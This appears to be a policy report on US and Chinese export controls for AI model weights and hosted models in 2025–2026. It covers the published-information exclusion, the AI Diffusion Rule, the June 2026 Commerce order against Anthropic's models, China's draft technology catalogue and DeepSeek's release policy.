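Hosted models raise a different problem because the weights never move. A user in Berlin sends a question to a computer in Virginia and gets an answer. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export unless they also receive the source code or technology behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website. Congress has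 been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that power now.

A model's answer can also be an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Using plain questions alone, the testers got every model to produce information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon or equipment. They did not build anything from the answers to check whether they were right. The article argues that the company running a hosted model is the exporter, since it decides who gets access. It does not address open-weight models. If someone in Brazil runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the answer never crosses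 a border, so no American exporter is responsible for it.

### Why posting weights needs no licence

The regulations do not cover published information. *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. The reasoning is that controlling widely available information would be futile and get in the way of research and public debate.

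The exclusion for published material predates the current AI industry. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) told researchers that they needed no licence to publish their results, or to send a paper to a foreign journal's editors before publication. Under the same principle, Nvidia or OpenAI can upload weights to Hugging Face without checking whether anyone in China will download them.

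Models released under the MIT and Apache licences clearly qualify for the exclusion because those licences allow free redistribution. A model might not qualify if its licence forbids users to pass it on, or if its developer limits access to approved researchers, as Meta did with its first LLaMA model. If a company fine-tunes published weights and keeps the result private, the new weights are an unpublished American item, and the regulations cover them.

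The government has made exceptions by keeping controls on some encryption software after publication, and on files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. As of August 2026, it had made no such exception for model weights.

### How comparable foreign products count

A company can also argue that a control is ineffective because of foreign availability. Under the regulations, this exists when a non-American source can supply an item of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. BIS may then remove or loosen the control. The 2018 statute also states as general policy that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are usually less effective.

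Foreign availability gives companies much weaker protection than the exclusion for published information. A developer that posts its weights can rely on the exclusion without asking anyone. To determine foreign availability, officials have to compare particular products, and Just Security points out that they do so one item at a time. That works tolerably for a machine tool that stays on the market for ten years. But the best open AI model has trailed the best closed one by roughly four to eight months, so a ruling that took half a year could be out of date when it arrived.

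The outcome also depends on what "comparable" means. In June 2026 a company in Lyon could have found foreign models good enough to summarise contracts, but later tests of Chinese models suggest that none were good enough to find and exploit unknown flaws in web browsers.

### The encryption cases

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. He sued in 1995. In 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication because it gave officials broad discretion,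 set no firm deadlines and did not provide for prompt review by a court.

The decision never became binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. That year another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may sometimes regulate code because of what it does when a computer runs it. The regulations still cover encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book.

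It is unclear how much of the 1999 Bernstein decision applies to model weights. People do not learn ideas by reading billions of numbers, so weights are closer to object code, and the judges expressly declined to decide whether object code is speech. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and check their work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections. If the 1999 decision is the guide, those would include narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. They would also limit how long officials could hold up a release, which matters when a delay may gain only a few months.

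### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first tried to control weights in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, though companies had until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a control, classified as 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, sending such weights to any country would require a licence. The control also covered weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, and fine-tuned or compressed versions of them.

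BIS adopted the controls out of concern that more capable models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Open models carry the same dangers, but BIS left them out because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing them without a licence outweighed the risks at the time.

The well-known open models of the day were also below the threshold. Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold.

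Because open models were excluded, some closed models needed no licence either. A closed model over the threshold was exempt if it was less capable than the best open one, since a hostile government would have no reason to steal weights worse than those it could download. A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training stayed under a set limit.

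This was a sort of automatic test of foreign availability. If an American company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese laboratory published a better one, the American model would no longer be controlled, because the published weights had made the control pointless. As open models became stronger, the rule would cover fewer closed ones. The rule therefore couldn't delay any open release, and foreign developers could weaken its control on closed models.

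The rule was never tested in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation, and told officials not to enforce it. BIS said it would publish a formal notice of the rescission, but Baker McKenzie later reported that the notice had not appeared and the regulations were unchanged. On 17 August 2026, the official text still contained the worldwide control on closed weights and the provision on foreign-made weights, although the government had said it would not enforce them.

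### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or its more powerful relative, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign persons inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

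Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because the government privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter covered all foreigners.

The letter cited concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the worry to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency, who thought users could get past the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that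 this was a good reason for the directive. The company had seen a demonstration in which the bypass method turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. Mayer Brown, which represents exporters generally, thought the government's fear of foreign intelligence use had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

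The letter restricted access by nationality, but an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. Under the letter, an American in Paris could keep using Fable 5, while a French student in Boston could not. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release |
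| 12 June | Commerce requires the licence, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

In a letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for any export of the two models, including deemed exports. Fortune (2026) reports that he attributed the change to two weeks of work with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, says that the models came back with new safeguards and changes to access, and that customers using them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait a little longer.

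On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was giving its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, which the government had requested but not ordered.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented application of export law because it restricted the mere use of a model. The order also contradicted BIS's three opinions on remote access. In ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire called it ironic that the administration had introduced its own controls on models after refusing to enforce its predecessor's.

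Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for extending it to every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose. The other is the section on emerging technologies in the 2018 statute. Under that section's procedure, the government identifies such technologies after public comment and considers what other countries are developing and whether a control would stop their spread. The private letter to Anthropic involved no public comment, so the company and its customers had no chance to argue that foreign substitutes existed.

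Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal on 30 June probably left a court with little to decide, and whether using a hosted model is an export remains unresolved.

### GLM-5.2 and Rio de Janeiro's model

On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model that companies in any country could run on their own machines. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see both releases, along with the Japanese company Sakana's product Fugu Ultra, as responses to the American order.

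Z.ai cannot have made GLM-5.2 in response to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 on Saturday morning, Beijing time, and GLM-5.2 was released on 13 June. Even in Washington time, that day ended less than 31 hours after the letter arrived, and training a large language model takes weeks or months. Z.ai had already used the same licence for GLM-4.5 in 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026. GLM-5.3 followed in September, so the June release fits Z.ai's schedule and the Commerce Department's action isn't needed to explain its timing.

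Graylin and Rosenwasser write about the announcements, though, and a company can rewrite an announcement within hours. Z.ai may have brought its release forward by a few days or changed its sales pitch when it saw the news. To show that, Graylin and Rosenwasser would need evidence of the original plan, which they don't provide, such as a scheduled date or messages to the hosting companies that had to prepare for the model.

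Rio's case is harder to judge. The city started from a finished model, and a light fine-tune can take hours, so it could in principle have adapted the model over the weekend. But cities do not usually work that fast, and AI Singapore, with a national budget, took 27 days to adapt a Qwen model. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not quote anyone from Rio on why the city published when it did.

The best evidence cited is Sakana's advertisement of "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", plainly a reference to American policy. It shows that a competitor saw a chance to win customers, but not that it won any.

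### Did users switch?

The shutdown looks like a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly changes one thing, letting researchers compare behavior before and after. Fable 5 disappeared overnight for reasons unrelated to customers' tastes, then returned. If people had turned to Chinese models because they couldn't get Fable 5, use of those models should have jumped in mid-June and perhaps dropped again in July.

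GLM-5.2 came out a day after the shutdown, which makes the order's effect hard to isolate because new models attract users anyway. As an invented example, suppose GLM-5.2 handled 500 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter in its first two weeks, while Z.ai's previous model had handled 300 billion at the same age. If traffic to Chinese open models had grown by half between the two launches, an analyst would expect 450 billion (300 × 1.5) without any shutdown. Only the other 50 billion could be an effect of the order, and some of that might be because GLM-5.2 was a better model. A serious estimate would have to make this kind of adjustment.

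Graylin and Rosenwasser don't attempt one. They report that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Nearly all of that rise must have come before June, because Lambert and Brand's narrower OpenRouter figures already showed a large Chinese majority in January. Graylin and Rosenwasser published on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, so they could not have known whether customers would return.

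Their examples of countries turning away from American models have the same problem. The examples are Singapore's national model and K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates, both built on Qwen. Both projects had adopted Qwen in 2025, and the Emirates had replaced it before the order.

The customers most likely to have switched probably had easier options than GLM-5.2. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have built much on it. Customers could return to the Anthropic model they had used the week before or try one of OpenAI's, either of which would have been much easier than finding hardware to run GLM-5.2 privately. They could also rent GLM-5.2 from a host, but British and American government testers found it to be months behind.

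After the order, Palantir, the American defence contractor, published a post encouraging customers to use open models so that they could "control their fate". Palantir sells software that works with many different models, so it gains if customers take the advice. The only customer named in published accounts is Legion LegalTech, which went to court to get Fable 5 back.

It is still plausible that the order damaged trust. A bank in Frankfurt choosing a model for the next five years would have good reason to consider that Washington switched one off over a weekend. But such decisions take months and appear in contracts and private installations, which public download counts mostly miss. In August, Nolan reported that American businesses were becoming more receptive to Chinese models and attributed this to the models' improving quality, which would have had the same effect without the order.

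### Can denial work?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that denying American technology to rivals doesn't keep the United States ahead. They say the gap with China narrowed during three years of chip controls, and suggest that the controls may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. Both conclusions depend on what Chinese companies would have done without the controls, which nobody knows, and the gap could have closed faster.

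Their point about researchers is stronger. They cite estimates that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The ban on foreigners therefore kept some of Anthropic's engineers away from the model they had built. Fewer were affected than these estimates imply, since some foreign-born engineers may be American citizens or permanent residents, whom export law doesn't treat as foreign persons. Even so, the Commerce Department took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, and only for Mythos 5.

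Khawam defends controls on a narrower basis, arguing that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, but that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. The June order is a good example. Commerce sent a letter to one company, and within hours nobody in the world could use the two models. No government could withdraw GLM-5.2 in the same way once thousands of people had copies of its weights.

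The two positions are compatible, because Khawam considers whether a control can constrain its targets, while Graylin and Rosenwasser consider what other countries do afterwards. Foreign intelligence officers who lost access to Mythos 5 could not replace its hacking skills with GLM-5.2. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) would count GLM-5.2 among the models that are four to seven months behind on the British estimate. An ordinary company that used Fable 5 to write software had several adequate replacements. The order therefore denied its targets something valuable for 18 days, and gave millions of other customers a reason to look for alternatives.

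That is a good argument for narrower controls, and the exemptions of 26 June were a step toward them. A licence limited to Mythos 5's most dangerous functions, or to users in a few countries, would have caused much less disruption, but it would also have been easier to evade. Users can lie about where they are, and an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in a country the control doesn't cover.

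Controls can stop an open model from spreading only before its release. The June order did not cause a delay in the sense used in earlier sections, because Anthropic had no plans to publish either model's weights.

### The position in December 2026

With the June order withdrawn and the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced, American companies face few export restrictions on models.

| What an American company does | How export law applies |
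|---|---|
| Posts weights on a public website | Outside the regulations, so no licence |
| Sends unpublished weights abroad | An export, but usually free of a licence while the 2025 control goes unenforced |
| Lets foreigners use a hosted model | Not an export under BIS's published opinions, though Commerce treated it as one in June |
| Runs a hosted model that gives a foreigner controlled military or technical information | Probably an export by the company |

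The controls China proposed in October take the opposite approach to hosted access. The debate in Washington is now partly about Chinese models. Lawfare quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table", and reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 others have warned against broad restrictions on open models.

In August, the White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and decided not to publish it. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework leaves out open-weight models, which may mean that the administration wants more American ones. Hedlin argues for going further and making safer American open models a national priority, so that the rest of the world doesn't come to depend on Chinese ones.

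Commerce can still send another letter, but nobody knows what would happen if it sent one to a company that was about to publish weights. The regulations cover weights only until they are published. The company could argue that the exclusion also protects the act of publishing, as it does for a researcher who sends a paper to a foreign journal, and that stopping it would be the kind of prior restraint that Bernstein challenged. The government could reply that it sent the letter before the weights were published. A court might take months to decide, and in the meantime the company would have to choose whether to publish and risk a penalty.

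## China's proposed export controls and its developers' release decisions

In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed treating the posting of an AI model on a public website as an export that can require a licence, though they promise to grant it almost automatically. Until then, China's AI rules had mostly concerned services for people in China. American export controls do not apply to a model once its developer has posted it publicly.

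### Filing before launch

Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost any public chatbot, the company must assess its security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions, many of them political. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

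These duties apply to whoever runs the service. The Measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so a company that only uploads weights to Hugging Face, which China blocks, does not have to file anything.

The filing rules still affect what foreigners download. Most of the large developers also run chatbots in China on the models they publish, so the training that gets a chatbot through the filing usually ends up in the published weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes this as a degree of political discipline built into the models at release. Users abroad can remove it with further training. The American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 without it in February 2025, about four weeks after R1's release.

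### The export catalogue

China regulates technology exports through a separate system. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that Chinese law counts any transfer of technology from China abroad through trade, investment or cooperation as an export. A government catalogue lists the technologies that companies may not export and those they need a licence to export. Companies can export any other technology without a licence once they have registered the contract.

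The ministries have used the catalogue to restrict AI exports before. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, they added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list, so ByteDance could no longer sell TikTok's algorithm without Beijing's permission.

For an ordinary licence, officials have 30 working days to review the application and another 15 to check the signed contract, about nine weeks in all. The exporter is not allowed to negotiate seriously with the buyer until the first stage is over. This procedure is poorly suited to an open release, which has no buyer or contract.

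### The draft of 16 October

In Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The text is in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), on the state news agency Xinhua's website. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to an interview with the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

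The thresholds are in an annex. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) and *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) give the same main figures. The first is from a small site that prints some of the Chinese wording beside its translation, and the second is an article from the magazine South Reviews.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Banned | Any size |
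| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned | |
| Agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Banned | Those that meet the performance thresholds for restricted agents |
| Large models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Licence | Any size |
| The most capable large models | Licence | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten |
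| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence | |
| Advanced agents | Licence | For example, planning a chain of 20 or more steps, running 60 or more agents at once, or using 200 or more tools, each with a minimum level of accuracy |
| AI chip design | Licence | Chips made at 14 nanometres or finer, or with advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | Licence | Technology for more than 10,000 accelerator chips |

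"Core data" is the most sensitive category in Chinese data law and covers data on national security, the most vital parts of the economy and major public interests. "Important data" is the next category down. A model's weights don't show which documents it was trained on, so enforcing either data rule would depend on the developer's own records.

Some of the proposed controls cover systems other than chatbots. One applies to agents that react within 200 milliseconds, direct at least ten units and beat more than 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks this could cover the decision-making software behind the AI players that Tencent and NetEase built for video games, although the companies could still sell the games abroad.

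The draft does not cover access to a model that stays on its developer's servers. The spokesperson said companies may offer foreigners even a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. They may also put lightweight versions on customers' devices. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If Alibaba installed an unpublished restricted model on a German bank's own servers, that would be an export and need a licence. The same model could qualify for an automatic licence if Alibaba ran it on its own cloud in Frankfurt.

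This is close to a mirror image of the American order of June 2026, which restricted only hosted models.

### Which models would need a licence

The ministries did not name any models. 荣 identifies three with more than two trillion weights: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below that threshold, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 is fully closed. The others are already available for download, and the announcement does not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers.

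The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is the same figure that the United States chose for closed weights in its unenforced rule of January 2025. For today's Chinese models it is probably the least important of the three. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each token, so

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, or about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with the Qwen3 generation, training would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Reaching that threshold would have taken more than 300 trillion tokens. The real number of operations is higher than this estimate, because some parts of the model are always active and later stages of training add more, but it is probably not nine times higher. K3 is over the size threshold,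 but a model's size is a poor guide to how much computing went into training it.

The annex's note defines the ranking threshold as a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model that ranks eighth when its developer finishes it may rank twelfth three months later, and would then not need a licence if it was under the other limits. The threshold's effect also depends on how officials count. If each of the leading American companies has three or four models near the top, they could fill the list and leave no Chinese model in it. If officials use rankings of video models too, MiniMax's H3 would need a licence despite having only 33 billion weights, because it ranked second in the world for turning text into video.

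Most Chinese models that people download are far too small to meet the thresholds for size or computation, and few would rank near the top ten. The proposed licences would apply to the few models closest to the American frontier.

### Whether open releases get automatic approval

According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin, the proposed controls exclude open models already released, and future releases can get automatic licences.

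The official statements support this, with some qualifications. In the body of the announcement, the ministries promise automatic licences only for certain biomedical deals. The spokesperson made the promise for open AI releases in an interview, saying they would get "automatic licensing and other facilitation" and could "basically" leave the country as soon as the company reports them. A developer would still have to apply, and the ministries could drop the promise from the final version.

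The exemption for public technology is also somewhat circular. A new model enters the public domain only when its developer publishes it, and the ministries list publication among the exports that get an automatic licence. Under the draft, Moonshot would have to notify the Chinese ministry before publishing a new model that met a threshold, whereas Nvidia can post one without telling the US Commerce Department.

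An automatic licence also cannot permit the export of a banned technology, so the wording on cyberattacks matters. The ministries would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. These entries could refer to specialised tools, but general models can now do both, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. If officials read the ban broadly, they could use it to block exports of a general language model that is good at hacking. The spokesperson said that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, but did not say whether malicious-code AI does, and described the danger as attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems.

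### Registration and the releases since October

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect on the day the ministries published it. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they export a listed technology. The requirement covers transferring ownership of the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign party take control of the company that owns it, and other cases the ministry may add. It also applies to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register.

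Publishing weights under a licence that anyone in the world can use looks like licensing the technology for use abroad, and at least two developers have treated it that way. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing (玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026)). MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day, according to Token Runner. The duty to register was less than a week old, so it cannot have delayed either company by more than six days. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, none of which an open release really has, so the ministry must have accepted some other answer.

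This was a registration, in which the exporter notifies the ministry without asking for permission, although *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, calls it an approval. Nobody has yet tested how the automatic licences would work.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had been on the hubs since 4 September, six weeks before the draft, so it falls under the exemption for public technology and does not test the new rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) wrongly implies that Z.ai published the model during the consultation. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test, because Moonshot had published its weights by early November, about three weeks into the registration period, and the ministries did not prevent it.

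The public comment period closed on 15 November. Token Runner checked the ministry's pages on 28 October and found no revised draft or final catalogue.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, two decisions that Chinese developers have often made together. The company compares each candidate model with the strongest model that people can already download.

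It makes sense for DeepSeek to approve hosted access and the release of weights separately, because it can reverse only the first. The draft export controls also treat the two differently, leaving hosted access unrestricted while weights may need a licence. A model could therefore be ready for customers long before DeepSeek is willing to publish its weights. Chinese developers have so far kept the gap between hosted access and published weights short, at eleven days for K3 and about three weeks for GLM-5.3.

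Comparing a candidate model with the strongest one already available for download is a version of the marginal-risk argument, and it is a reasonable test for one cautious company. If every developer adopts the same rule, the effect depends on how far the rule lets a candidate exceed the strongest downloadable model.

Suppose each developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on some dangerous skill, such as building exploits, and publishes only if the candidate scores no more than *m* points above the strongest downloadable one. If that one scores *B*₀ today, the highest possible score after *k* releases is

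*B*ₖ = *B*₀ + *km*

| Permitted margin | Developers, each releasing twice a year | Highest possible score after a year, starting from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Any number | 30 |
| 5 points | 1 | 40 |
| 5 points | 5 | 80 |

With a margin of 5 points, every release passes, but the level still rises by 50 points in a year if all five developers use the whole allowance. Adding developers speeds up the rise, even though each follows the same seemingly careful rule. The rule does slow down a developer who is far ahead. A company with a model that scores 50 could not publish it today, but it could after others had raised the level to 35, 40 and 45. It might even raise the level itself by publishing weaker models first, unless it left its own releases out of the comparison.

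With no margin, the level stays at 30 as long as everyone complies and the tests are exact, but neither is likely. If one developer outside the arrangement publishes a model that scores 45, everyone else can immediately go to 45, so the least cautious developer sets the limit for all of them.

Errors in testing have a similar effect. Suppose a candidate is 2 points more dangerous than the strongest downloadable model, and the measured difference has a typical error of 3 points. The candidate then has about a one-in-four chance of appearing no more dangerous and passing. If five developers each have such a candidate, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Once released, that model becomes the standard for later candidates. Wrongly blocking a model keeps it off the hubs but doesn't lower the standard, because nobody can withdraw the weights that set it.

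DeepSeek could prevent this drift by adding a fixed ceiling to its policy, but if it did so alone, it would lose users to any rival whose policy only compared models with each other. For now, the strongest downloadable models are mostly Chinese, so DeepSeek's limit depends largely on what Moonshot and Z.ai release.

### What Beijing intends

The draft alarmed people who rely on Chinese models. On the day it appeared, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* whether it was the end of China's large open models. This looked plausible because Reuters had reported in July that officials had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) carries Reuters'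 account of those talks and of the draft.

Webster, writing in August, two months before the draft, argued that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Xi Jinping had said in a July speech that China must encourage "open source and openness", which many observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster pointed out that the phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and that Xi's next point was about security and controllability. Since Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by legal or other means, Webster concluded that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable.

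He gives several reasons why they might welcome the releases. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, attract investment and talent, and undercut expensive American services. They also help companies that don't have enough chips to easily serve many users and train the next model at the same time. Moonshot ran into this problem when it suspended new subscriptions for K3.

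Webster doubts the common prediction that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown. Reaching a large audience in China means using platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, and running the best models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely trigger. The draft fits that view, since the spokesperson's first justification for the AI controls was the danger of malicious code.

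In an October 2026 column for The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke interprets the draft as a show of power in which Beijing keeps open models available while making clear that it could cut off the supply. She expects a cutoff would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry.

Officials and state media describe the draft as routine, and the spokesperson said it was not aimed at any country. According to 玉渊谭天, an account tied to the state broadcaster, work on the revision began in the first half of 2026, and lawyers who took part in the discussions said that the ministries had adjusted some thresholds after companies raised concerns. The account is not a neutral source, but the exemptions for hosted services and for companies' own overseas clouds do look like ones that Alibaba or DeepSeek would have asked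 for.

荣 points to a different motive, which has little to do with open weights. In 2025 the AI agent company Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The registration duty for changes of control covers this kind of sale, which the government could block only after the companies had agreed to it.

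Events since October fit Thorbecke's reading better than the idea that a shutdown is coming. Beijing had an easy opportunity to end large open releases when DeepSeek and MiniMax registered theirs, and it didn't take it. But the threshold for the world's top ten is hard to explain as routine administration, because developers publish most of the strongest Chinese models. The draft would give the ministry notice of each such release and the power to refuse a licence later. The government already had other ways to stop a release, as Webster notes, but a licence requirement would be easier to use because an official would only have to leave an application unanswered.

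### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Despite this rivalry, the United States and China have discussed the dangers of AI directly. They agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account said AI should remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

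None of the terms officials have described covers publishing weights. A joint limit could delay a capability for longer than either country could alone, but the two would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish, and "guardrails" is too vague to settle that. Of these terms, the incident channel is the most likely to involve open models. If someone used GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, officials in Washington could raise it with Beijing, and Beijing could press Z.ai to hold back its next model.

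## Bans and hosting limits on foreign open models

Since January 2025, several governments have blocked DeepSeek's app or banned it from official devices. Proposals in the United States would go further by punishing Chinese developers and making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host, but the country had adopted none of them by mid-October 2026. No measure so far has stopped people from downloading the weights.

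### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's app sends what users type to servers in China, and data-protection regulators responded within days of the app becoming popular. Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked the company on 28 January 2025 how it handled personal data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

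DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it agreed to suspend new downloads of its app from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The Korean regulator found that the company had sent prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without users' consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

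| Place | Date | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 3 February 2025 | Banned use by government agencies |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Banned the app and website on federal government devices |
| South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Had new downloads of the app suspended |
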